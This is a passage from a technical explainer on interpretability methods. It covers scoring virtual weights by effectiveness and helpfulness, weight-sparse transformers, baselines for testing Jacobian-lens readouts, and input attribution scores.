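where s is the activation of the weight's source. For a token, s is 1 where the token is present and 0 elsewhere. Suppose one weight from a token has size 3 and points to a word that the model gives a probability of 0.0001, while another has size 1 and points to a word with a probability of 0.2. When the token is present, the larger weight contributes 0.00045 and the smaller one 0.08, about 180 times as much. A large weight can therefore be nearly irrelevant if other parts of the model always make its target very unlikely.

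Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when someone removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If removing a weight raises the loss, the weight was helpful, and if the loss falls, it was harmful. For a weight that affects a single logit,

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · y_j]

where y_j is 1 if token j really comes next and 0 otherwise. When s and w are positive, the logarithm is negative. A positive weight toward a token that never follows its source is therefore harmful wherever it has any effect.

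The two scores are closely related. When s · w is small, expanding the logarithm gives

helpfulness ≈ w · E[s · (y_j − p_j)] + effectiveness

The first term is zero if the model predicts token j about as often as it occurs when the source is active. A model that could adjust every virtual weight separately would reach this balance, and removing any of these weights could then only hurt the model's predictions or have no effect. A harmful weight therefore suggests that the shared dimensions forced a compromise. But it could also come from incomplete training, and this model's loss was still falling when training ended.

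### Which large weights matter

The model's training text includes capitalized titles of scientific papers, some containing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E". But the largest token-to-logit weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible capitalized continuations.

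This example is especially convincing because it involves only tokens and logits. Nobody can attribute the strange connection to a badly trained transcoder.

For other components, the largest weights are informative. One feature activates on Chinese text, and its largest output weights are on the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. Another feature activates mainly at the ends of French words, but its largest output weights are on Arabic-script tokens. A label based on top output tokens, like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, would associate this feature with Arabic. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights stay high in the list.

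Input weights can be misleading too. Another feature activates strongly only on newlines, usually in blocks of repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects a token's position. The newline token has only a small positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights.

The position weights have little effect on when the feature activates, because position contributes both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Most of the necessary input comes from attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". This input is similar for newlines and other whitespace, but the other whitespace tokens have negative weights that prevent the feature from activating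 on them. The feature therefore depends on both the context and the current token, whose weights mainly suppress the feature on tokens where it shouldn't activate. Ranking the weights by effectiveness revealed the whitespace and newline weights, which the larger positive weights had hidden.

### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 8.32 nats for guessing uniformly.

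| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.07 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. Removing weights by size instead increased the loss much more at every level. Most virtual weights in this model therefore have little effect on its predictions on ordinary text.

Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights spread across the range of effectiveness, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so only a rank near the very top is good evidence that a weight is helpful.

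In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects are tiny, but tens of percent of all weights were still helpful when Turner and colleagues counted only statistically significant effects. The total benefit of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

These results are disappointing for reading a whole model from its weights. After removing 85% of the virtual weights, about 50 million remain, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million weights, or 2.4% of all the virtual weights. That estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could do more damage. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better ranking wouldn't help much and that the model needs a different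 set of components, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

### Cheaper scores: ERA and TWERA

Larger models have far too many feature pairs for anyone to measure the helpfulness of each. A cheaper option is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic on how often its two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) comes from a method that Dunefsky and colleagues developed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Anthropic researchers later added a target-weighted version, TWERA. For a source feature with activation a_i, a target feature with activation a_j, and a virtual weight V between them,

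ERA = V · E[a_i, counted only where a_j > 0]

TWERA = V · E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

ERA is the average amount that the source contributes to an active target. TWERA emphasizes places where the target is strongly active, and the division keeps common targets from dominating the list.

Suppose a source feature activates at strength 1 on 1% of tokens. It has a weight of 5 to a target that is never active on the same token, so the ERA and TWERA for that weight are both 0. It also has a weight of 0.5 to a second target, which activates at strength 1 on 2% of tokens, including half of those where the source is active. This smaller weight ranks higher on both scores, with an ERA of 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 and a TWERA of 0.5 × 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.125.

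Both scores can miss inhibition. If a strongly negative weight keeps its target inactive whenever the source is active, the two features are never active together, so the weight scores 0 despite its important effect. The whitespace weights of the newline feature work in a similar way. To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues calculate the effectiveness of a weight into a feature from what the feature's activation would have been without that weight. The scores can also be too high, because a tiny weight between two features that are nearly always active together can outrank a much larger one.

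Turner and colleagues found effectiveness and a modified version of expected attribution quite similar in their model. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy network with 128 features and compared several ways of finding the weights its task required. Methods based on the gradient of the loss, or on learning which weights to keep, did far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA, which take little compute. The researchers had to freeze one of the network's two matrices to reproduce the original behavior, and the network is very simple, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to language models.

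### From a large weight to a claim about the model

A large virtual weight can suggest a connection, but we need data to tell whether the connection matters. The easiest way to check a weight from one token to another is to count how often the pair occurs in text. For a weight between two features, one can first check whether both are ever active together, treating negative weights separately, and then either measure the weight's effectiveness or remove it and measure how the loss changes.

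ERA, TWERA and effectiveness each multiply the virtual weight by a statistic from real runs, so they aren't weight-only baselines. If one of them predicts an interpretability result better than the raw virtual weight does, the improvement comes from knowing which features or tokens occur together, rather than from the weights alone.

A weight's effectiveness also depends on the text used to measure it. Interference weights are still part of the forward pass, and an unusual input could activate a source and target that do not activate together on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A security test may therefore need to consider weights that can safely be ignored when explaining typical behavior.

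The one-layer model is also much simpler than the models people use. It has no normalization, so each virtual weight has the same direct effect per unit of source activation in every text, which isn't true in most models. It also has no later layers to amplify or cancel a contribution, and no connections that pass through several heads in a row. Effectiveness and helpfulness still take fairly little compute to calculate for weights that directly affect the logits, but Turner and colleagues say the other families don't scale well to the largest models.

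Larger models show signs of the same problem. Anthropic researchers had previously found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This doesn't prove that the weights are interference, since a larger sample might include texts where they matter, and some negative weights may be keeping their targets inactive. The percentages from the tiny model shouldn't be applied to a larger one without new measurements.

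### Models trained to have few weights

Another approach is to train a model with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. To find the part of a model that performs a task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss on that task low. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

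One of these circuits determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough for a person to inspect them all, and the circuit uses 9 of them. However, these models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders* describes a related approach that instead makes the virtual weights between transcoder features sparse.

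A small circuit can still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The same removal procedure found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task. The task was to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the model had no reason to learn. Removing many components at once can evidently create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

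Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. Their test has four steps:

1. Set a weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write short rules, as Python code, that describe where the weight matters.
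3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. This should undo at least 75% of the change in loss.
4. Restore it only where the rule doesn't apply. This should undo at most 25%.

A rule can't apply to more than half of all positions, because otherwise one that was always true would pass step 3. A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its best rule passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

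| Model | Passed on the original text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori, same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero MLP weights. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The drop from 13.2% to 1.5% in the dense model also shows how easily a rule can fit the text used to come up with it.

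The interpretable weights were concentrated among those with the largest effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 were robustly interpretable. Dense models had few or no weights with such large effects, which makes their weights harder to test as well as to interpret. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. The ranking of sparse models above dense ones is more dependable than the exact percentages, which changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules.

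Most of the successful rules depend on a single token. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". But a weight in the quotation-mark circuit lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open, and the current token alone doesn't show whether a string is open. For this weight, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass. The best rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

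## Testing a lens readout

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. They take it as evidence that the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs. The first step in testing this interpretation is to check how often "spider" ranks that high after other texts, which depends partly on what the lens contributes regardless of the text.

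### Three lenses and their fixed parts

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats the vector h at a middle layer as if it were the final vector:

scores = W_U norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final normalization. The formula amounts to assuming that the later layers add nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, replaced this assumption with a trained correction:

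scores = W_U norm(Ah + b)

The lens has a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, trained to bring its predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions at the same position.

The J-lens uses derivatives instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in which row i, column j gives the change in coordinate i of an output per unit change in coordinate j of an input. Gurnee and colleagues compute how small changes in h at one position affect the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens. If J is the average, then

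scores = W_U norm(Jh)

| Lens | Fixed parts besides W_U, γ and β | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | |
| Tuned lens | matrix A, vector b | the model's final predictions at the same position |
| J-lens | matrix J | the average effect of h on the final vectors at the same and later positions |

Only h and the mean and scale that norm computes come from the run. Setting J to the identity matrix is a convenient way to check an implementation, because it turns the J-lens into the logit lens.

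Apart from normalization and any final bias, a token's J-lens score is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, Jᵀ(γu_w), called the token's J-lens vector. These vectors differ between layers, so a baseline based on norms or cosine similarities should use the J-lens vectors of the layer being tested rather than the rows of W_U, which may have quite different lengths and angles. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the residual stream, so noise there will tend to raise the scores of the same groups of words together.

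### Why a fixed matrix needs data

J is the same for every text once someone has estimated it, but the weights alone don't determine it. Suppose that only one MLP comes after h, and that its neurons pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. Leaving out normalization and biases, the Jacobian is

I + W_out D W_in

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Which neurons are active depends on the text. Averaging over many texts replaces each entry of D with the share of tokens on which that neuron is active. The weights supply W_in and W_out, and the data supply the activity rates. A neuron with very large weights that is active on one token in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its full effect to J. Attention works similarly, because the derivatives depend on where each head attends in each text.

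The J-lens is therefore not a weight-only baseline, even though its vectors don't change from one prompt to the next. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study a model's uncertainty, describes J as specific to a model checkpoint but independent of the task. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens estimated from only 10 prompts beat both older lenses on their tests.

Some details of the averaging matter more than the number of prompts. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the official code adds up each starting position's effects on itself and all later positions, then averages over starting positions. The first token of a 128-token text affects 128 positions and the last affects only one, so anything unusual about early positions gets a lot of weight. In the GPT-2 replication from the first section, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the J-lens's average median rank in early layers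 from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408.

J, the average Jacobian, can differ from the slope of an ordinary regression of the final vectors on h. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two are equal if h follows a normal distribution and the output is a function of h alone. But in a transformer the final vectors also depend on other positions. The regression slope therefore includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies h, while the Jacobian is computed with the other positions held fixed.

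In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda gives a related reason for preferring derivatives. If h represents basketball, a regression will also predict whatever the later layers usually compute about basketball. A very small change in h is unlikely to make those layers add new associations, so the Jacobian stays closer to what h represents now. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request.

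Yan and colleagues' derivation also exposes a fixed part of the readout. With μ as the average of h over many texts,

Jh = J(h − μ) + Jμ

A regression would use the average final vector in place of the J-lens's Jμ. With either method, this last term is the same for every text, so it can push the readout toward the same words each time.

### Read an average activation and unrelated texts

The simplest check is to apply the lens to μ instead of h and save the top 50 words. If "spider" is among them, its appearance after the web prompt means little. Because normalization makes the scores depend on h as a whole, another useful check is to run the lens on a few hundred real texts about other subjects, at the same layer and preferably at the same kind of token.

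People trying a public J-lens demo reported that sexual words appeared near the top of a Qwen model's early-layer readouts whatever the topic, but not in a Gemma model's. If such words appear in one readout for an arithmetic question, that isn't enough to conclude that the question caused them.

Belrose and colleagues tested for fixed preferences across the whole vocabulary. They averaged a lens's predicted probabilities and the model's final predicted probabilities over many texts, then measured the KL divergence between the two averages. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 model, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own predictions. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. In two other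 models of the period, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers, a result that doesn't depend on context.

The tuned lens had much less bias, but that doesn't make its readouts specific to the text. A lens that ignored h and always returned the model's average prediction would have no bias by this measure. The tuned lens partly behaves this way in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A has almost no effect, and removing b makes its readouts nearly identical to the logit lens's, so its better predictions at those layers came from b, which is the same for every text.

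The more layers and positions a researcher searches, the more likely a given word is to appear by chance. The top 10 words at each of 25 layers and 20 positions make 5,000 entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an average word would appear 0.1 times by chance, and a word with a long J-lens vector could appear far more often. Choosing the layers in advance limits the search. *U-Space* always reads at two-thirds of a model's depth. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues. It also measures how well the lens's total probability on a list of evaluation-related words separates the behavior of interest, and does the same with a control list.

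Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar check by telling models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout at several layers. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared, which rules out a static explanation.

A context-free explanation is harder to dismiss, because naming the concept in the prompt put it in the readout on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. But telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the rate well below that for a mention alone. The prompt named the concept in both cases, so the name's presence can't explain the difference.

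### Subtract the fixed token bias

GPT-2's final bias adds a fixed score for each token w, u_w · β, to every readout, whichever lens produced it. A LessWrong commenter had measured a correlation of about 0.67 between these scores and log token frequency, close to the 0.656 from the GPT-2 replication.

The logit lens was the early readout in the first section whose median rank worsened from 43 to 910 without these scores. At the same layer, the J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. An uninformative readout would rank the model's eventual top word at about 25,000, so the J-lens did worse than chance without the scores. The eventual top words are probably mostly common ones. If so, a fixed preference for rare words in Jμ could produce this result. Giving the lens an average activation would show whether it has such a preference.

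The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, both before and after the subtraction, so the frequency bias doesn't explain the difference between them.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time by rebuilding h as a sum of those vectors. β isn't part of the vectors, so it doesn't follow that the bias inflates the estimate, as the commenter also argued. In the commenter's own test, removing the bias left top words rarer than the median in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 large. That fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that larger GPT-2 models depend much less on β.

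Llama, Qwen and Gemma have no β to subtract. For these models, one can check whether the readout's scores correlate with log frequency, and whether the words of interest still stand out among about equally common words. The tuned lens has a second source of fixed scores, b, so it is also useful to test the lens with and without b.

### Standardize each token's scores

Subtracting β does nothing about the advantages of tokens whose vectors are long or point along μ, but standardizing removes both. For each token w, run the lens on a set of reference texts, record the mean and standard deviation of its score, and compute

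z_w = (score_w − mean_w) / sd_w

The list then ranks words by how unusual their scores are for them.

Differences in the length of tokens' unembedding vectors could affect claims about which language a model thinks in. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. Nanda suggests that English tokens might have slightly longer unembedding vectors, perhaps because they are more common. A list of the highest scores would then favor English even if the model's computation did not.

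As an invented example, suppose "big" scores 3.0 and its Chinese counterpart scores 2.5. Both words average 0 over the reference texts, with standard deviations of 1.5 for "big" and 1 for the Chinese word. "Big" has the higher raw score, but the Chinese word has the higher standardized score, 2.5 compared with 2.0.

Nanda offers the idea only as a possibility and still thinks that the evidence, on balance, favors English as the model's default. Standardization would be a fairly easy way to test the idea. If English words keep their lead after it, their norms weren't responsible. A lost lead would be harder to interpret, because a model that really uses English concepts in most texts would also give English tokens a high mean and a large standard deviation. It would help to include reference texts in several languages and report the results for each language separately.

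Standardization can also rank a token too highly. If a token's score hardly ever changes, its standard deviation is tiny, so a trivial increase can send it to the top. Removing unused tokens from the vocabulary and setting a minimum standard deviation both help.

### Count the distinct top words

A lens can score well while returning almost the same list every time. In the GPT-2 replication, the author altered a J-lens by setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero. The remaining entries came from two coordinates with unusually large activations. The altered lens won at 7 of 11 layers, although it produced only nine different top words.

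Nine distinct words is clearly too few here, but the right number depends on the prompts. A good comparison is the number of distinct words the model itself ranks first on the same prompts. Another is a predictor that always returns the most common tokens in the same order. If this predictor matches the lens's median rank, that rank is not evidence that the lens picks up anything specific to the text.

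Repetition in a readout can be a sign that it reflects the text, since a passage about spiders might keep "spider" in the readout for several tokens. But a lens might also return the same word whatever the text. To distinguish these cases, Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the same word stays on top at nearby positions and compared that rate with the rate after shuffling the positions. A lens that always returned a comma would score the same on both. Sonnet 4.5's readouts were close to the shuffled baseline in early layers and well above it in the middle ones.

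When Gurnee and colleagues extended their method to about 12,700 whole words, many of which span several tokens, they also found that a small set of these words ranked high in a large share of transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. Removing those words worked well, though the researchers admit it isn't a principled solution.

### Feed the lens random directions

This check replaces h with random vectors of the same length and records which words the lens outputs. Length doesn't affect the J-lens or the logit lens, because normalization removes it. But the tuned lens adds b before normalizing, so a longer vector reduces b's effect.

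Rotating all the J-lens vectors together is equivalent to rotating h in the opposite direction, because both change the scores in the same way. The rotated vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them, so any pattern that remains after the rotation comes from that geometry rather than from a match with h. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so random vectors with the same covariance as h make a stricter baseline.

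The scores should also look different from noise. Gurnee and colleagues measured their excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and positive when a few scores are far larger than the rest. It was near 0 in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and rose after that, so there is little reason to trust words read from those first layers. A positive value doesn't prove that the words are meaningful, because token vectors of unequal length produce some excess kurtosis even from random input.

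They also used random directions to estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once. They rebuilt h by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than the same step did with random directions. The median was around 25 vectors in the middle layers, which together explained at most 10% more of the variance in h than random directions did. Unless μ is subtracted from h first, some of the 25 could be vectors that point along μ and are active in every text. Comparing the active vectors across unrelated texts would reveal this, though the comparison with random directions wouldn't.

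A method's advantage over random directions can also come partly from how it constructs its vectors. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about 10 times as strongly as random directions, while it amplified the output vectors of individual neurons no more than random ones. But J measures what later layers respond to, so its vectors naturally point in directions that those layers amplify. The comparison supports the claim that J-lens vectors have unusually strong downstream effects, but the result would be more surprising for a method that didn't use derivatives.

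### Words that the prompt leaves out

The most direct evidence for the J-lens comes from prompts where the researchers know which unspoken word the model should need. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of these prompts, including questions like the one about the spider, multi-step arithmetic, and couplets that require planning a rhyme. They counted a word as recovered if it ranked in the lens's top k at any layer at one chosen position, and they combined the results for many values of k into one score.

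The J-lens did best on all six sets. The tuned lens did worst, and recovered almost nothing in two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor next-token prediction a strength, because they want the lens to show intermediate steps and not the output.

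The missing word changes from prompt to prompt, so a fixed preference can't explain success across a whole set. A context-free signal might explain some of it. "Spider" is closely associated with "webs" and "spins", so averaging static embeddings of the words in the prompt, an easy baseline to add, could well rank it near the top. This baseline should do poorly on arithmetic, because the same numbers can produce different intermediate values. "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" requires 21, while "(4 + 7) * 2 + 17" requires 11. For the first expression, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5, which is hard to attribute to word association. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model also changed its answer from 8 to 6, but that tests a separate question, whether the model uses the vector.

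### GPT-2 and Qwen

Nanda and two colleagues replicated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, using newly written versions of the six sets and a J-lens estimated from 25 texts. They read the missing word with the J-lens and tried swapping it inside the model. For comparison, they read or swapped the word's Chinese equivalent and the final answer, and read the word with the logit lens.

| Set | J-lens compared with logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests | Nanda's result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
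|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | much better | replicated |
| Typo | much better | replicated |
| Association | slightly better | low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Facts in two steps | slightly better | weak, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry | much better | failed |
| Arithmetic | much better | failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up, but only two of the six sets replicated clearly. He counts the association set as a success because related words ranked much higher than others, though the test accepted only one word. The poetry and arithmetic failures could come from mistakes in the new tests or from a weaker model. The facts may have been too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a direction for Frenchness, a model could get from champagne to Paris without a separate step for France.

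Yan and colleagues ran the J-lens on the same six kinds of task in Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position where a missing word reached the top 10. The average was 18.7. It rose to 22.1 when they estimated J from only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians, and fell to 17.1 when they used only effects on the same position. This is good evidence that the choice of positions affects the lens. But without a count for control words, we can't tell how many of the 18.7 appearances were due to chance or a fixed preference.

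The GPT-2 replication appears to contradict all this. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Its one win was effectively a tie, with median ranks of 220 and 221.

Those tests measured how high each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting that token. The logit lens is a strong baseline here, since Belrose and colleagues note that it works reasonably well for GPT-2. A coding error is unlikely, because the author checked the derivatives numerically and confirmed that the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly.

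A second GPT-2 result is harder to reconcile with the J-lens's purpose, because the J-lens also did worse at predicting the words one to five positions ahead, a task where it should have had an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the gap was 8 to 9 nats, which means the J-lens gave those words thousands of times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller, at 5.0 nats for the nearest word and about 7.3 for the farthest. Ranks might have shown a smaller gap, because a probability-based score heavily penalizes confident errors.

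Another small test on GPT-2 medium suggests a partial explanation. The strongest directions in J gave too much weight to punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved its match with the model's next-token predictions at every layer tested. This improvement is partly inevitable because a large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens alone scored 0.275, so J may have contributed something useful. Some of these comparisons used only 32 samples.

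The GPT-2 tests are most convincing as a warning about rank measures, because they show how much a token bias or a handful of filler words can affect ranks. They provide little evidence about whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate words in large models, since none of them tested for such words. Nanda's replication did, in a model about 75 times the size of GPT-2 medium, so it deserves more weight on that question despite its mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have the same structure. Testing GPT-2 on unspoken words that its output demonstrably depends on, with control words and a static-embedding baseline, would be more informative than another comparison of next-token ranks.

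## Testing an attribution score

Suppose a model reads "The chef in Kyoto burned the" and predicts "rice". Input attribution gives each token, such as "Kyoto", a score for its contribution to that prediction, while component attribution scores attention heads, neurons or features. Most of these scores are products, and at least one factor is usually fixed before the model reads the text:

| Score | Fixed factor | What the run supplies |
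|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | the token's embedding, e_t | the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding |
| Integrated gradients | e_t minus a baseline embedding | the gradient, averaged along a path from the baseline |
| Norm-based attention score | the matrices W_V and W_O | the attention weight and the vector the head transforms |
| Direct logit attribution | the unembedding vector, with γ folded in | the component's output and the final scale s |
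| Direct edge in an attribution graph | the virtual weight between two features | the first feature's activation |

A high score may come mostly from the fixed factor. To check, one can measure how much of the score is predictable without the rest of the text.

### A long embedding with an average gradient

The gradient g of a logit with respect to a token's embedding gives the change in the logit per unit change in each entry. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to turn it into one number per token. One is the gradient's length, which measures how sensitive the logit is to that token. The other, gradient times input, is a dot product:

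score = g · e_t = ‖g‖ ‖e_t‖ cos(g, e_t)

This is a linear estimate of how far the logit would fall if someone set the embedding to zero. Here are some invented numbers for the sentence about the chef:

| Token | Gradient length | Embedding norm | Cosine | Score | Average score in other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Kyoto | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
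| burned | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

"Kyoto" has exactly the average gradient, but it gets the highest score because its embedding is twice as long as the others. It scores about as high in any text. Only "chef" has a score that differs from what the same token usually gets. Zeroing "Kyoto" might well lower the logit the most, so the 0.30 isn't an error, but it isn't evidence that this sentence makes "Kyoto" especially important.

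In a real model, long embeddings may not get such an advantage. Gradient times input also equals the rate at which the logit changes per proportional increase in the embedding's length. In models such as Llama, the normalization before the first attention layer cancels that length. The part of the gradient that passes through this normalization shrinks as the embedding gets longer, and it is perpendicular to the embedding, so it adds nothing to the dot product. Researchers therefore have to measure in each model whether long embeddings get higher scores.

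A contrastive version replaces the logit with the difference between two logits, such as "rice" minus "toast". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which credits the idea to Yin and Neubig, gives a formula in which the gradient changes but the embedding e_t stays the same. The contrast removes whatever raises both logits equally, but not the effect of the embedding's length.

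Integrated gradients deals with a different problem, which is that the gradient can be 0 even when the input contributed to the output. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the output of 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from the baseline x = 0 to x = 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get the correct total of 1.

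For a language model, the distance is e_t minus the baseline's embedding, so the choice of baseline changes the fixed factor. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the padding token as its baseline. A weight-only prediction of those scores should therefore use each token's distance from the padding embedding rather than the norm of its embedding. The same study divides all the scores in a text by the sum of their absolute values, because their size depends on the scale of the embeddings. This makes scores easier to compare across texts but doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a text.

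### How well the norm does by itself

Nobody has published a systematic test of how well weight-only quantities predict attribution scores. The closest is a comparison by Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, who used the norm of a token's input embedding as an attribution score in its own right. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks, removed tokens in order of score, and measured the damage. These are the results for Llama 2:

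| Task | Random order | Embedding norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (higher is better) | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| Entailment (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.442 | 0.448 |
| Question answering (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.272 | 0.353 | 0.336 |
| Sentence similarity (lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.237 |

The norm beat random order in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and beat both gradient methods in 4. It did especially well on sentence similarity. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the sentence pairs in that dataset often start similarly and differ in a rare word near the end, and rare words tend to have embeddings with large norms. A fixed number per token can therefore be a strong baseline on some datasets and nearly useless on others. The experiment compares how well the rankings find important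 tokens, but it doesn't test whether one ranking predicts another, so the norm and the gradient score could succeed on different tokens.

Another test is to leave the embedding out of the score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scored tokens by gradient length alone, then zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring 5% to 20%. In Llama 3.2 3B, on passages whose last word depends on the wider context, this lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 1.16 on average. The drop was 1.12 with gradient times input, 0.67 with integrated gradients and 0.23 with random choice. Gradient length and gradient times input were also about equal on translation and in the three other models tested. The embedding factor evidently wasn't what made gradient times input work in these tests. This doesn't settle whether the scores are contextual, because a token's gradient length may be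 much the same in every text.

### Attention and the vectors it moves

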